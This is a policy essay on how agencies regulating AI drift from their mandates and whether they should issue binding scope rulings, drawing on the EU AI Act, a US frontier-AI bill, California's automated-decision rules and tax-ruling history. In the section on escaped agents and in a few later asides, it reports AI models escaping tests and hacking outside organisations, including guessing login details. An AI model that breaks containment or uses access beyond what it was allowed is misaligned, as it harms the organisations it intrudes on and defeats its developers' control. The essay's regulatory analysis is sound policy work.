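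Critics thought an agency that depended on oil revenue would avoid strict safety enforcement. Carrigan found little evidence for this. The revenue division had its own offices, computer systems and kind of staff, and its main problem was poor coordination with the safety side. The department had separated the two on purpose when it created MMS in 1982. Before then, a scientific agency had collected the revenue so badly that the government lost several hundred million dollars a year.

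Leasing and safety were much closer together, since a single division handled both. The department had combined these tasks because two agencies had previously shared them, duplicating some work and overlooking other work. A conflict was possible here, and there were signs of one. Some scientists told reporters that managers routinely overruled them when they warned of environmental risks. In 1991 MMS began discussing safety management systems with the industry, but the resulting standards stayed voluntary until after the spill.

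Carrigan argues that MMS's choices followed what politicians and the public wanted. From the mid-1990s, presidents, Congress and many voters favoured more offshore drilling to reduce the country's dependence on foreign oil. He does not claim that MMS regulated well, and it may have neglected safety.

This explanation is convincing, though incomplete. A separate safety agency would have faced the same politicians, but its head would have had no leasing targets to meet and more reason to warn the public. Combining leasing and safety in one agency may therefore still have made matters worse.

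The spill figures are the most useful part of the MMS case for thinking about AI. Offshore spills were at historically low levels until the agency's last year. Carrigan notes that such a record proves little when disasters are rare but enormous. A count of known AI incidents could mislead a legislature in the same way. In July 2026, it would have missed the Medicare breach, which apparently nobody had noticed yet.

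### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency has faced all three complaints about drift over a single set of rules. Voters created the agency through a ballot measure, Proposition 24. The law requires it to write rules on people's rights to get information about, and opt out of, businesses' use of "automated decisionmaking technology, including profiling" (quoted in a comment published by the California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). The law doesn't specify how much AI this covers.

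The definition in the agency's first draft, from December 2023, was very broad. As quoted by Syrenis, a privacy software company, it covered any system that used personal information and computation to make a decision or even to "facilitate human decisionmaking". A spreadsheet that helped a manager compare job applicants might have qualified.

The formal proposal of November 2024 was somewhat narrower. SHRM's *What Is ADMT?* says it covered technology that made a decision, replaced a human decision or "substantially" facilitated one. Fisher Phillips' *Battle Over California's Proposed AI Rules* adds that it applied to significant decisions such as hiring, to extensive profiling of consumers and to some training of the technology.

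In their *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), 18 of California's 120 legislators told the California Privacy Protection Agency that it had no authority to regulate any AI, because Proposition 24 did not mention AI. They also cited an estimate that the rules would cost $3.5 billion in the first year. ITIF, a think tank, likewise accused the agency of turning a privacy law into AI regulation in its *Comments California Privacy Protection Agency's Proposed AI Regulations* (2025). In April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency of "significant unintended consequences", as quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*.

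The legislators' letter is weaker evidence of what the legislature wanted than it appears, because the California Chamber of Commerce drafted it. The letter's lead signer confirmed this to Bloomberg Law (*California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule*, 2025). But one of the agency's own board members, Alastair Mactaggart, thought the rules went further than the statute allowed, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms*. His objection is harder to dismiss as hostility to privacy law because he had sponsored Proposition 24.

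The board voted 5–0 on 24 July 2025 to adopt a much narrower version. IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports that it had removed the references to AI and behavioural advertising. The final definition covers only technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decisions. The first draft would have covered software that ranks applicants for a recruiter, but the final rules may not cover it if the recruiter makes a genuine decision. Morgan Lewis' *CPPA Board Finalizes New Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments* (2025) explains that the agency dropped its broader restrictions on AI so that the legislature could act first.

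The final rules still cover a company that lets an AI system reject loan applications by itself. The company must tell consumers about the system and generally let them opt out. These duties apply from 1 January 2027, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*.

The campaign group Consumer Watchdog made the opposite complaint, that the agency had abandoned its purpose by giving in to industry. LAist reported that businesses and their associations had submitted 90% of the early comments on the draft.

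The legislators were wrong that the agency had no power over any AI. A rule on automated decisions has to cover decisions made by AI, or businesses could escape it by using newer software. The legislators had a better case against the broadest drafts. A tool that only helps a person decide is not clearly "automated decisionmaking", and rules on training are even further removed from the decision. The final rules are closer to the statute, though they protect fewer people.

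### Whether drift can be useful

Defenders of active agencies argue that some drift is useful because technology changes faster than law. The privacy group EPIC and its allies pointed out in their *CCPA Open Letter* (2025) that many of the businesses telling the California agency to wait for the legislature were also fighting bills there. An agency that always waits would let such opponents block both regulation and legislation.

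Italy's order against ChatGPT is the best example of useful adaptation. The data protection authority applied existing duties on personal data without waiting for the AI Act, so it did not need to claim authority over a new subject.

California's legislature, however, moved faster than the agency. The governor signed almost 20 AI bills in 2024 alone, while more than three years will have passed between the agency's first draft and the date when companies must comply. Stretching a mandate invites opposition, and dealing with it can take up the time that stretching the mandate was meant to save. An agency can also lose powers it already has, as the FTC did after it tried to limit advertising to children.

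The case for letting agencies adapt their mandates is stronger in Washington, where Congress has moved slowly on AI. Even there, an agency should apply its existing duties to new technology and ask Congress for new ones. The need to adapt also doesn't justify neglect, such as quietly ceasing to test models.

### Design features that limit drift

Creating separate agencies is the most drastic remedy for neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two workers should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to the one who puts in more effort overall, and the hardest to the other. The employer can then reward measured results without drawing effort away from the tasks that are harder to measure. They also find that each task should be only one person's responsibility. But their model leaves out any benefit from combining tasks, and the history of offshore drilling shows how large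 that benefit can be.

Testing advanced models and licensing radio networks need little coordination with each other, so giving them to separate agencies should do little harm. But supervising a hospital's doctors has to be closely coordinated with supervising the AI they use. This is another reason to supervise advanced models separately from their uses.

A cheaper remedy is a separate unit within an existing agency, as in the Dutch plan. The revenue division at MMS suggests that this can keep one mission from overwhelming another, but can also lead to poor coordination. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* also warns that separating missions within an agency can weaken coordination, and that ranking them can lead staff to neglect the lower-ranked ones.

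A law could also forbid the agency to move AI staff or money to other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should restrict side activities most strictly when the main work is hard to measure. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule on AI supervisors, but it would be easy to try and would stop an agency head from using model testers to clear a backlog of complaints.

Even when a law ranks an agency's goals, the agency has discretion over how far to pursue each one. Congress told the National Park Service to put conservation before visitors' facilities, but Biber notes that the agency still has to decide how many roads and car parks are too many. A law that put AI safety first would likewise leave an agency to decide how much testing is enough.

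Legislatures can address the cause of neglect most directly by requiring better measurement, such as blind trials with deliberately flawed models. The Forest Service's slowness in counting owls suggests that an agency should not run such tests on itself.

Congress sometimes lets a second agency comment on the first agency's decisions, which the first can ignore, or gives it the power to block them. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has this kind of blocking power when another agency's project threatens an endangered species. Biber expects blocking power to work better than comments against neglect but to cause more delay and litigation. For AI, a public testing institute could comment on most of a supervisor's decisions and have a veto only over models that might cause mass casualties.

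Finally, the law could set a minimum number of AI examinations. *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior* used the annual reports of three American bank supervisors, from the 1960s to 2006, to track how often they examined banks for breaches of consumer law. The agencies' attention to consumers rose and fell with politics, financial crises and each agency's history. The findings therefore cast doubt on the idea that an agency's structure explains most regulatory failures. A legal minimum would keep AI examinations from disappearing in quiet years, but an agency could meet it with shallow ones, so the legislature should also have outsiders check their quality.

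## Binding rulings on scope: the case for and against

A law can require an agency to examine a minimum number of AI models only if the agency can tell which models the law covers. Developers also need to know this, preferably before they start building a model. Several AI laws and bills leave unclear which models they cover.

### Disputed boundaries in AI law

The FRONTIER Act, the American bill that would create an Under Secretary for AI Security, covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. A developer can add up its own computing, but it also has to know which operations to count. In the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) "or other substantial modification" of an earlier model.

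Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and trains it further using another 2 × 10²⁵. The finished model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the threshold, but the start-up performed less than a fifth of them. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the bill makes the start-up a frontier developer. If it does, the start-up has to publish a report on the model before release and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, regardless of the company's size.

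The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the model's weights, that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Counting training operations is a poor test for such a change, since a developer can add a feature without training anything. The definition also doesn't say when a change makes an assessment necessary, which is what a developer would want to know. The Under Secretary would have to set criteria by regulation.

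In the EU AI Act, the main boundary for products depends on what a system is for. The Act lists "high-risk" uses in eight areas, including education, employment and policing. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk rules if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
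- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, unless a person properly reviews it.
- It only prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies. The company that provides a system decides for itself whether the system meets a condition, and a market surveillance authority may check later. Software that sorts university applications by level of study meets the first condition, but software that judges whether applicants are suitable does not. A company can't escape the rules just by having a person check the results or by splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules. The Commission would also treat several linked AI agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

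This matters for general-purpose products. Under the general part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company that markets an AI system for almost any use is taken to intend high-risk uses too, unless it consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertisements show the product screening job applicants. The high-risk rules will apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, so many companies have to classify their systems in the next year.

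### The dispute over escaped agents

The AI Act's research exemption has caused a more urgent dispute, because the OpenAI and Anthropic models that hacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026 escaped during tests. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce serious risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run.

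Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers disagree. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company sells a product or puts it into use. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

A related question is whether the Act covers models that developers use in-house and never sell. The law firm Weil thinks it generally doesn't, unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to rely on this reading. The article cites a technical report in which OpenAI found that an internal research model had played the broadest confirmed role in the breach of Hugging Face.

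*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the most careful attempt to reconcile the Act's provisions. On this reading, the Act arguably does not cover research and testing before a company puts a model to work. Once the company uses the model in-house, the Act applies, unless the company built the model and uses it solely for scientific research. The relevant definition also refers to a provider's own use "in the Union", so whether the Act applies may depend on where the company runs the model.

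Pistillo distinguishes this from the question of when a developer's duties begin. If the Act covers a model because the developer sells it, the developer's duties also apply before release. A developer testing a new model may not yet know whether it will sell the model, and so may not know which duties apply during the test.

The Commission seems to read the Act broadly. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after an incident in May, when its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was also reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

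### From general guidance to binding rulings

Agencies can answer scope questions in several ways. The table ranks them roughly by how firmly they bind the agency, starting with the weakest.

| Form of answer | What the agency commits to | Use for AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| General guidance | Usually nothing, though it is awkward to ignore | The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems |
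| Service desk answer | Usually nothing, though it may address the company's own facts | The Commission's desk and Germany's |
| No-action letter | Staff say they would not recommend enforcement | Not among the AI Act's tools |
| Regulatory sandbox | No fines for participants who keep to the plan and follow guidance in good faith | Part of the AI Act |
| Declaratory order | A formal decision on what the law means or how it applies | The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI-generated voices |
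| Binding ruling | The agency cannot disown the answer against an honest applicant who keeps to the stated facts | No general procedure in the AI Act or the FRONTIER Act |

The European Commission says its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says national authorities are expected to follow them. So a company that follows them has a good argument against a fine, though no guarantee of avoiding one. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

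The draft guidelines advise companies that are still in doubt to ask the AI Act Service Desk or a market surveillance authority. The Commission set up the desk to "provide the legal certainty needed" to expand trustworthy AI, according to its *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025). But under the disclaimer in the Commission's *Legal notice*, the site's information is general, may be out of date and is not legal advice. The disclaimer doesn't mention replies to individual companies, but a cautious company would not risk a product by relying on such a reply.

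Sandboxes protect companies from fines under the AI Act, but only for a limited time and purpose. If a data protection authority takes part and gives guidance, companies are also protected from fines under privacy law. Companies remain liable for damage to other people. A company can ask for a report on what it did and learned in the sandbox. Market surveillance authorities must take this report into account in the company's favour, but they don't have to accept that the product is outside the high-risk rules.

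The AI Act also presumes that the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, pose "systemic" risks, and it places extra duties on their developers. A developer must notify the Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply. This procedure is the closest the Act comes to an individual ruling on scope, but a decision in the developer's favour does not bind the Commission, which can later designate the model on its own initiative.

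American agencies have a general power to issue declaratory orders that remove uncertainty about the law. In February 2024 the FCC used a declaratory ruling to confirm that old restrictions on calls with artificial voices also cover voices generated by AI. Such an order doesn't necessarily settle the matter for everyone. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial courts hearing private lawsuits under the same law need not accept the FCC's interpretation. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act mentions no procedure for advance rulings, so a developer would probably have to seek a declaratory order or wait for the regulations.

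EU customs law offers binding rulings on a similar question. An importer can ask in advance which tariff category a product belongs to. The ruling normally lasts three years and binds both the importer and customs authorities throughout the EU. The importer therefore doesn't have to ask each of the 27 member states separately, as a company with an AI product might have to.

### The case for binding rulings

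Companies that don't know whether a duty applies have a reason to put off preparing for it. Suppose a start-up is designing software for recruiters. If an agency tells it at this stage that the software is high-risk, it can build in record-keeping and human oversight. If it finds out after launch, it may have to rebuild or withdraw the product. A large developer can pay lawyers to estimate the risk, but a start-up may avoid the market.

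General guidance helps, but it can't cover every design, and the agency can change it. Changes are a particular danger in the United States, where the president can now dismiss FTC commissioners at will. A company might spend millions of dollars relying on one chair's guidance, only for the next chair to reject it. A binding ruling would protect the company whether the agency changed its position for political reasons or because it had honestly reconsidered the law.

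Requests for rulings can also inform the agency about products that are not yet on the market, because a company has to describe its plans to get an answer. This would be especially valuable with advanced AI, because so much of the risk arises inside the companies developing it. If a developer had asked in early 2026 whether the AI Act covered in-house agents with internet access, the Commission would have had to take a position on the research exemption before the summer's escapes. It could then have published its answer without naming the developer, so that every other developer knew its view.

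Another argument for binding rulings is fairness. A government that can't decide for months whether a law covers an incident is in a weak position to punish a company for guessing wrong. A ruling can also go against the company, and a company told that a rule applies has no excuse for ignoring it.

### The case against

The main objection to binding rulings is that companies can use them to learn exactly where the law stops applying, and are then protected when they design products just outside it. Suppose a company's agent scores job applicants and rejects those with the lowest scores. The agency rules that this is high-risk. The company then asks about an agent that only ranks applicants, then one that groups them, then one that highlights parts of their applications. After a few answers, the company knows the smallest change that would take its agent outside the rules, even if recruiters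 would use the last version much like the first.

Published examples also help companies find where the rules stop applying. But an agency that has issued only guidance can still act when it sees that a company has exploited a gap, whereas an agency that has given the company a binding ruling cannot, perhaps while competitors copy the design.

AI also makes it harder to say what "the stated facts" are. A developer might truthfully tell an agency that it tests an agent in a sealed environment, and get a ruling that the test is exempt research. If the agent then escapes, it is unclear whether the developer has kept to the stated facts, even though it told the truth as it knew it. Gori raised a similar problem with EU product liability law, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether an AI company should only have to say that it didn't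 want this to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.

An agency could make containment a condition of the ruling, so that the protection ends if the agent escapes. That would be sensible, but the developer would then lose certainty in the case that worried it most.

Rulings on AI may also go out of date quickly. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the AI Act rests on the tacit assumptions that a system has clear limits when it goes into use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. Neither assumption is safe for an agent that can use new tools and plan its own steps. A bicycle classified by a customs officer is unlikely to become a different kind of product within three years, but an agent that schedules interviews today may be advising on whom to hire after its next update. A ruling that covered "the product" in general would protect both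 versions of the agent.

Issuing binding rulings would also take up scarce staff. If 30 developers each submitted four questions a year, and each question took an engineer two weeks, the agency would need about five full-time engineers just to answer them. That is about a seventh of the staff in the EU AI Office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models. Companies also have an incentive to ask about the rules they most want to avoid, which may not be what the agency most needs to examine.

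### Why uncertainty can cause too much or too little compliance

Supporters of rulings often assume that uncertainty makes companies too cautious, while opponents count on some uncertainty to keep companies well within the law. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that uncertainty can make companies either too cautious or not cautious enough.

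In a simple version of their model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, and pays for the harm it causes if a court holds it liable. At the ideal level of care, spending another €1 million prevents €1 million of harm. If the company knew it would always have to pay for the harm, it would choose this level.

Uncertainty changes the calculation in two ways. The company may escape liability even if it was careless, so it has less reason to be careful. But extra care also makes liability less likely, so the company has a reason to go beyond the ideal level. It will spend too much if, at the ideal level,

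rD > 1 − P

P is the company's chance of having to pay, D is the harm it would have to pay for, and r is how much P falls when the company spends one more unit on care. The right-hand side, 1 − P, is the company's chance of not having to pay.

Suppose the harm is €20 million and the company has a 50% chance of having to pay. If the law is only slightly vague, spending another €1 million on care might lower that chance by ten percentage points. The left-hand side is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is above 0.5, so the company spends too much. If the law is so vague that the same spending lowers the chance by only one percentage point, the left-hand side is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, which is below 0.5, so the company spends too little.

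The result suggests that companies tend to be too careful when a rule is slightly vague and careless when it is very vague. The disputed research exemption looks very vague. A developer may think that better containment would hardly affect whether the AI Act applies to its tests, so the Act gives it little extra reason to improve containment. The FRONTIER Act's "substantial modification" could become only slightly vague once the regulations exist, and developers might then publish reports on minor updates just to be safe.

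### What a ruling does to compliance: an example

A company that is unsure whether a rule applies to it must often choose between complying fully and not complying at all. Suppose compliance would cost €5 million, the penalty for a breach is €50 million, and there is a 60% chance that the rule applies. The company cares only about money and can ask for a free binding ruling. If the agency says the rule applies, the company complies, because the agency now knows about the company. If not, it spends nothing. The expected cost of asking is therefore 0.6 × €5 million = €3 million.

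The alternative is to ignore the rule. If the agency detects 20% of breaches, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.2 × 50 = €6 million. The table gives the expected costs, in millions of euros, at this detection rate and two lower ones.

| | 20% detection | 12% detection | 5% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply without asking | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ignore the rule | 6 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Ask and follow the answer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
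| Companies that comply if there are no rulings | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Companies that comply if rulings are available | 60% | 60% | 0% |

At 20% detection, a company that can't get a ruling complies, because complying costs €5 million and not complying costs an expected €6 million. If it can get a ruling, it prefers to ask for one. Four in ten such companies then learn that the rule doesn't apply to them and stop complying. Opponents of rulings can cite this column.

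When the chance of being caught is 12%, rulings have the opposite effect. Companies would otherwise ignore the rule, because the expected penalty is only €3.6 million, but when rulings are available they ask for one, and the six in ten that the rule covers start to comply. At 5%, companies neither comply nor ask, because the expected penalty is only €1.5 million. Rulings are therefore unlikely to help an agency that rarely catches anyone. Most AI supervisors may be in this position at first, since even OpenAI was slow to notice its own agent's breach of the Medicare portal.

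The 60% doesn't affect the choice between asking and ignoring the rule, because it changes both costs in the same proportion. A company prefers to ask whenever the expected penalty for breaking a rule that definitely applies is greater than the cost of complying. Free rulings therefore attract companies that would obey the rule if they knew it applied. A clear general rule would work just as well on these companies, without any applications, so rulings are most useful where the agency can't write one because the answer depends on each product's details.

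A fee would make rulings less useful. A company with a 20% chance of being detected would pay up to €2 million for a ruling, but one with a 12% chance would pay only €0.6 million. A €1 million fee would therefore deter the companies that rulings bring into compliance, while those that rulings release from it would still apply.

Real companies have other reasons to request a ruling or to avoid requesting one. A bank might insist on a ruling before it buys an AI product, while a developer might fear that applying for one would draw the agency's attention to its other work.

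### When the line follows the danger

In the 20% column, 40% of companies stop complying with a rule that never applied to them. Whether this is a net loss depends on whether the rule covers the dangerous products. Suppose there are 100 such companies, and 40 of them stop complying, saving €200 million in total. If their products are harmless, this is pure gain. But if four of the products each cause €100 million of harm that compliance would have prevented, the public loses €400 million, twice what the companies save, even though the rulings were legally correct.

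The EU's test for high-risk systems matches the actual danger fairly well. Software that only sorts applications by level of study is much less likely to treat an applicant unfairly than software that evaluates applicants, and an agency can tell them apart by examining the product. Binding rulings could work here if they applied to one version of a product and one intended use, and ended when either changed significantly. They would have to bind every market surveillance authority in the EU, as customs rulings bind every customs authority. Each ruling should also cover the whole system, so that a company couldn't have its parts cleared separately. There is time to set this up before the high-risk rules take effect.

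The FRONTIER Act's threshold tracks danger less closely. Computing power is a useful sign of what a model can do, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less of it. If better methods halved the computing required, a model that now takes 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations would take 9 × 10²⁵ and fall outside the law, though it would be just as dangerous. The bill directs the Under Secretary to aim the threshold at models that pose catastrophic risks, but only allows the Under Secretary to raise it. A developer could stop just below the threshold and hold a ruling that confirmed it was exempt. Congress should let the Under Secretary lower the threshold too. Most questions about counting operations are also the same for every developer, so a regulation should answer them. Individual rulings would add little except in unusual cases.

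Of all the limits on scope, the research exemption corresponds least to the danger. An escaped agent does the same damage to the companies it hacks whether its developer was testing it, using it in-house or selling it. A binding ruling that in-house tests are exempt would give a developer lasting protection for some of its riskiest work. A ruling that they are covered would be safer, but a court might later disagree, and it would be odd to settle such an important question in a confidential answer to one company. The Commission should publish its interpretation now as general guidance, which it can revise after the next incident, and ask the EU's legislators to define the limits of the exemption in the Act.

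## What tax rulings show

The arguments for and against binding rulings on AI are mostly predictions, but tax authorities have issued binding rulings for decades. *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (Givati, 2009) reports that by 2005, 28 of 30 countries in a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, offered advance rulings. The United States and Luxembourg had opposite problems with them. Few American taxpayers asked for a ruling, while Luxembourg approved almost everything that companies sent in.

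### How a private letter ruling works

An American taxpayer who plans a transaction can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a private letter ruling, which applies tax law to that taxpayer's facts. Givati describes the procedure as of 2007. The taxpayer has to give its name, a complete account of the planned transaction and other information about its business, and pay a fee, which was $10,000 for most requests. Within 21 days an IRS official meets the taxpayer and says, if possible, which way the ruling is likely to go. The written answer often takes three to six months, but can take up to a year if the question is new or the facts are complicated.

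A taxpayer who carries out the transaction substantially as described can rely on the ruling. Whatever the answer, the IRS sends a copy to the officials who would examine the taxpayer's return.

A taxpayer that expects an adverse ruling can withdraw its request at any time before the IRS signs the ruling. From 2002 to 2006 taxpayers withdrew about 320 of 1,652 requests a year, nearly one in five. When a taxpayer withdraws, the IRS still tells its examiners what it was about to decide, and they take this into account in any later audit. An AI agency should copy this rule. Otherwise a developer could learn that the agency considered its plan illegal, withdraw the request and go ahead without the agency's inspectors hearing of it.

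Since 1977 the IRS has published its private rulings about three months after issuing them, without names or identifying details. It began only after losing two freedom of information cases. By law nobody may cite a private ruling as precedent, but lawyers do so anyway, and courts often treat the rulings as evidence of how the IRS interprets the law.

### Why few taxpayers ask

The IRS issued 5,782 private letter rulings in 1981 and 1,436 in 2007. In 2007, taxpayers also filed 79,479 internal appeals of audit results and 30,869 tax cases in court. Givati concludes that taxpayers rarely use the private letter ruling procedure, which most tax scholars consider indispensable.

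The comparison exaggerates the gap. Many of the appeals were probably about facts, such as whether a business expense was real, which no ruling could have settled in advance. The IRS also publishes a list of questions it refuses to rule on. Even so, there were 55 appeals for every ruling, and appeals were increasing.

Givati's explanation is that requesting a ruling is usually a bad strategy because it guarantees the IRS's attention. The IRS audited only about 1% of returns, so most taxpayers who didn't ask would never have to defend their interpretation of the law. The largest companies could expect an audit almost every year, but an auditor may miss a doubtful item in a huge return unless the company has requested a ruling on it.

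The national office, which issues the rulings, also has better experts than the district offices that carry out audits. Better experts make fewer mistakes, whether for or against the taxpayer. This doesn't help the taxpayer, who can appeal a mistake that raises the tax and keep quiet about one that lowers it.

Publication also makes the IRS more cautious. Other taxpayers will demand the same treatment if the national office accepts a generous interpretation in a ruling, whereas they don't find out when an auditor accepts one.

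Finally, a taxpayer can gain by acting first. In Givati's example, a transaction would earn $100,000 before tax. The tax is either $20,000 or $80,000, with an 80% chance that a court would choose the higher figure. The expected tax is therefore $68,000, which leaves the taxpayer $32,000. Another transaction would leave it $40,000 for certain.

If the taxpayer asks first and the IRS answers $80,000, the taxpayer will choose the other transaction, and no court will ever review the answer. If the taxpayer has already gone ahead, the $40,000 from the other transaction is no longer available, so the taxpayer will go to court for an expected $32,000 rather than accept the $20,000 that the IRS would leave it. The IRS may then give in if it thinks this is a bad case to fight because losing would set an expensive precedent.

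Givati also sees two reasons to request a ruling. First, a taxpayer who follows a ruling cannot incur a penalty, but Givati thinks this matters little, because the IRS can rarely penalise a reasonable interpretation, even one that would probably lose in court. Second, a request can put pressure on the IRS to accept less tax. If the other transaction in the example would bring in only $10,000, the IRS would collect more by accepting $20,000 on the original plan than by insisting on $80,000, because the taxpayer would then switch to the other transaction.

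Taxpayers do ask for rulings when a mistake would be ruinous. A company that spins off a subsidiary wants to be sure that the deal is tax-free, because otherwise its shareholders will owe tax and may sue the managers. Spin-offs and transactions by private foundations accounted for 123 rulings in 2007. This fits Givati's account, although he derives his reasons from taxpayers' incentives and doesn't measure which reason matters most.

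Most of these reasons would apply to AI companies. A small company that sells hiring software may expect no inspection for years, so it has little reason to ask for a ruling. The developers of advanced models already have the AI Office's attention, but they know far more about their models than the office does, and asking about in-house agents would show the office where to look. Releasing a model without asking may also work well for them, because an agency that would have objected beforehand may hesitate to take the model away from millions of users.

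This weakens the argument that an agency would learn about dangerous plans in advance from requests for rulings. The companies with the most doubtful plans have the most reason not to request one. An agency that needs to know about such plans has to make developers report them.

### Rising fees and falling requests

The IRS charged nothing for a ruling until 1987. The standard fee then rose to about $4,000 in 1990 and $10,000 in 2007, both in 2007 prices, and in 2021 it reached $38,000. US government policy is that agencies should generally recover the full cost of such services from their users, which can make fees keep rising as applicants drop out. Suppose a rulings office costs $10 million a year and handles 1,000 requests, so each applicant pays $10,000. If 200 applicants drop out but the office still needs the same lawyers, the fee for the other 800 rises to $12,500, and more of them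 leave. Eventually, only applicants with a great deal of money at stake remain.

But fees explain only part of the American decline. The number of rulings had already fallen to 3,920 by 1989, when the fee was no more than $600, and it stayed roughly constant from 1993 to 2006 despite the higher fees. Givati therefore looks for the explanation mainly in taxpayers' strategy.

If a government offers rulings on AI, it should still pay most of the cost itself, because high fees would drive away start-ups first.

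### Luxembourg's rulings office

Luxembourg charged nothing for tax rulings until 2015, and it had many applicants. In November 2014 an international group of journalists published hundreds of these confidential rulings, in a scandal that became known as LuxLeaks. A former employee of the accounting firm PwC had leaked most of them.

*The Untold Tale of a Tax Rulings Haven* (Lederman, 2024) traces the practice back to the Netherlands. In the 1970s Dutch tax inspectors began to give rulings individually, and advisers took the same question to several inspectors to find the most favourable answer. The Dutch government responded by moving the work to a single team in Rotterdam and tightening its rules. Some Dutch advisers then moved to Luxembourg.

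Marius Kohl ran Luxembourg's tax office for financial and holding companies for 22 years. He had a staff of about 50, but only he could approve the office's rulings. His authority to issue them rested on an internal memorandum from 1989, a few typed pages long. The OECD's 2005 survey still listed Luxembourg as one of the two countries that offered no advance rulings.

Marian (2016), in *The State Administration of International Tax Avoidance*, analysed 172 of the leaked rulings, dated 2003 to 2010. Kohl had approved all of them, about 40% on the day he received the request, although some requests were hundreds of pages long. On 21 April 2010 he received at least 11 new requests and approved eight of them, along with four older ones. His approvals were a standard paragraph that gave no reasons. Another former PwC employee testified that the firm sent Kohl 30 to 40 requests every Wednesday.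 Lederman found that 126 of the 172 requests in Marian's data were dated on a Wednesday.

Luxembourg's government replied that companies usually explained complicated transactions to officials before filing a request. Marian's figures give this some support. In the 98 cases with enough dates to measure this, about 85% of the time between first contact and approval passed before the formal request. But the files don't show what the two sides discussed, so nobody can tell how much Kohl examined. When the *Wall Street Journal* asked him how he had checked the prices companies reported, he licked his thumb and held it up.

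The sample may not be typical, because PwC submitted 170 of the 172 requests. But Luxembourg also rejected no pricing agreements in 2012 or 2013, according to EU statistics that Lederman cites.

### How a ruling could remove most of the tax

Luxembourg's ordinary corporate tax rate was about 29%, but the rulings let companies pay that rate on only a tiny part of the money that passed through the country. Suppose a multinational lends €1 billion to a foreign business through a Luxembourg subsidiary, which receives €60 million a year in interest. A ruling might set the subsidiary's taxable income at 0.125% of the loan, or €1.25 million. The subsidiary would then pay about €360,000 in tax, compared with €17.4 million on the full €60 million.

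The subsidiary passes nearly all the interest on to its parent company. Luxembourg treats this payment as interest, which the subsidiary can deduct, while the parent's country treats it as a dividend and might not tax it. The borrower has already deducted the interest in its own country, so the profit goes largely untaxed.

Marian calls this "arbitrage manufacturing". Companies often avoid tax by exploiting differences between the laws of two countries. Here Luxembourg, a third country, created the difference and collected a small tax that worked like a fee. A tax authority normally has a reason to be careful, because a generous ruling costs its own government money. But Luxembourg's rulings brought in money, and other governments bore the loss.

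AI agencies are in a position more like Luxembourg's than the IRS's. If an agency wrongly exempts a model from safety rules, its own budget doesn't suffer, and many of the victims may live abroad. A small country might attract AI companies by interpreting the rules generously. If a ruling from one national authority bound all the others in the EU, companies would look for the most accommodating authority, as tax advisers did with Dutch inspectors. A single EU office should therefore issue these rulings. The Dutch experience also shows that the office has to cover the whole market, or some of the business will move across the border.

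### Whether the rulings lowered taxes or risk

*Tax Avoidance through Advance Tax Rulings* (Huesecken and Overesch, 2019) compared 136 multinationals whose advance rulings were leaked with 5,683 that did not appear in the leaks, over 16 years. After the rulings, the first group's effective tax rate, meaning the share of worldwide profits that goes to tax, fell by about four percentage points relative to the second group's. For a company with a profit of €1 billion, that is worth about €40 million a year. Advisers reportedly charged about €50,000 per ruling.

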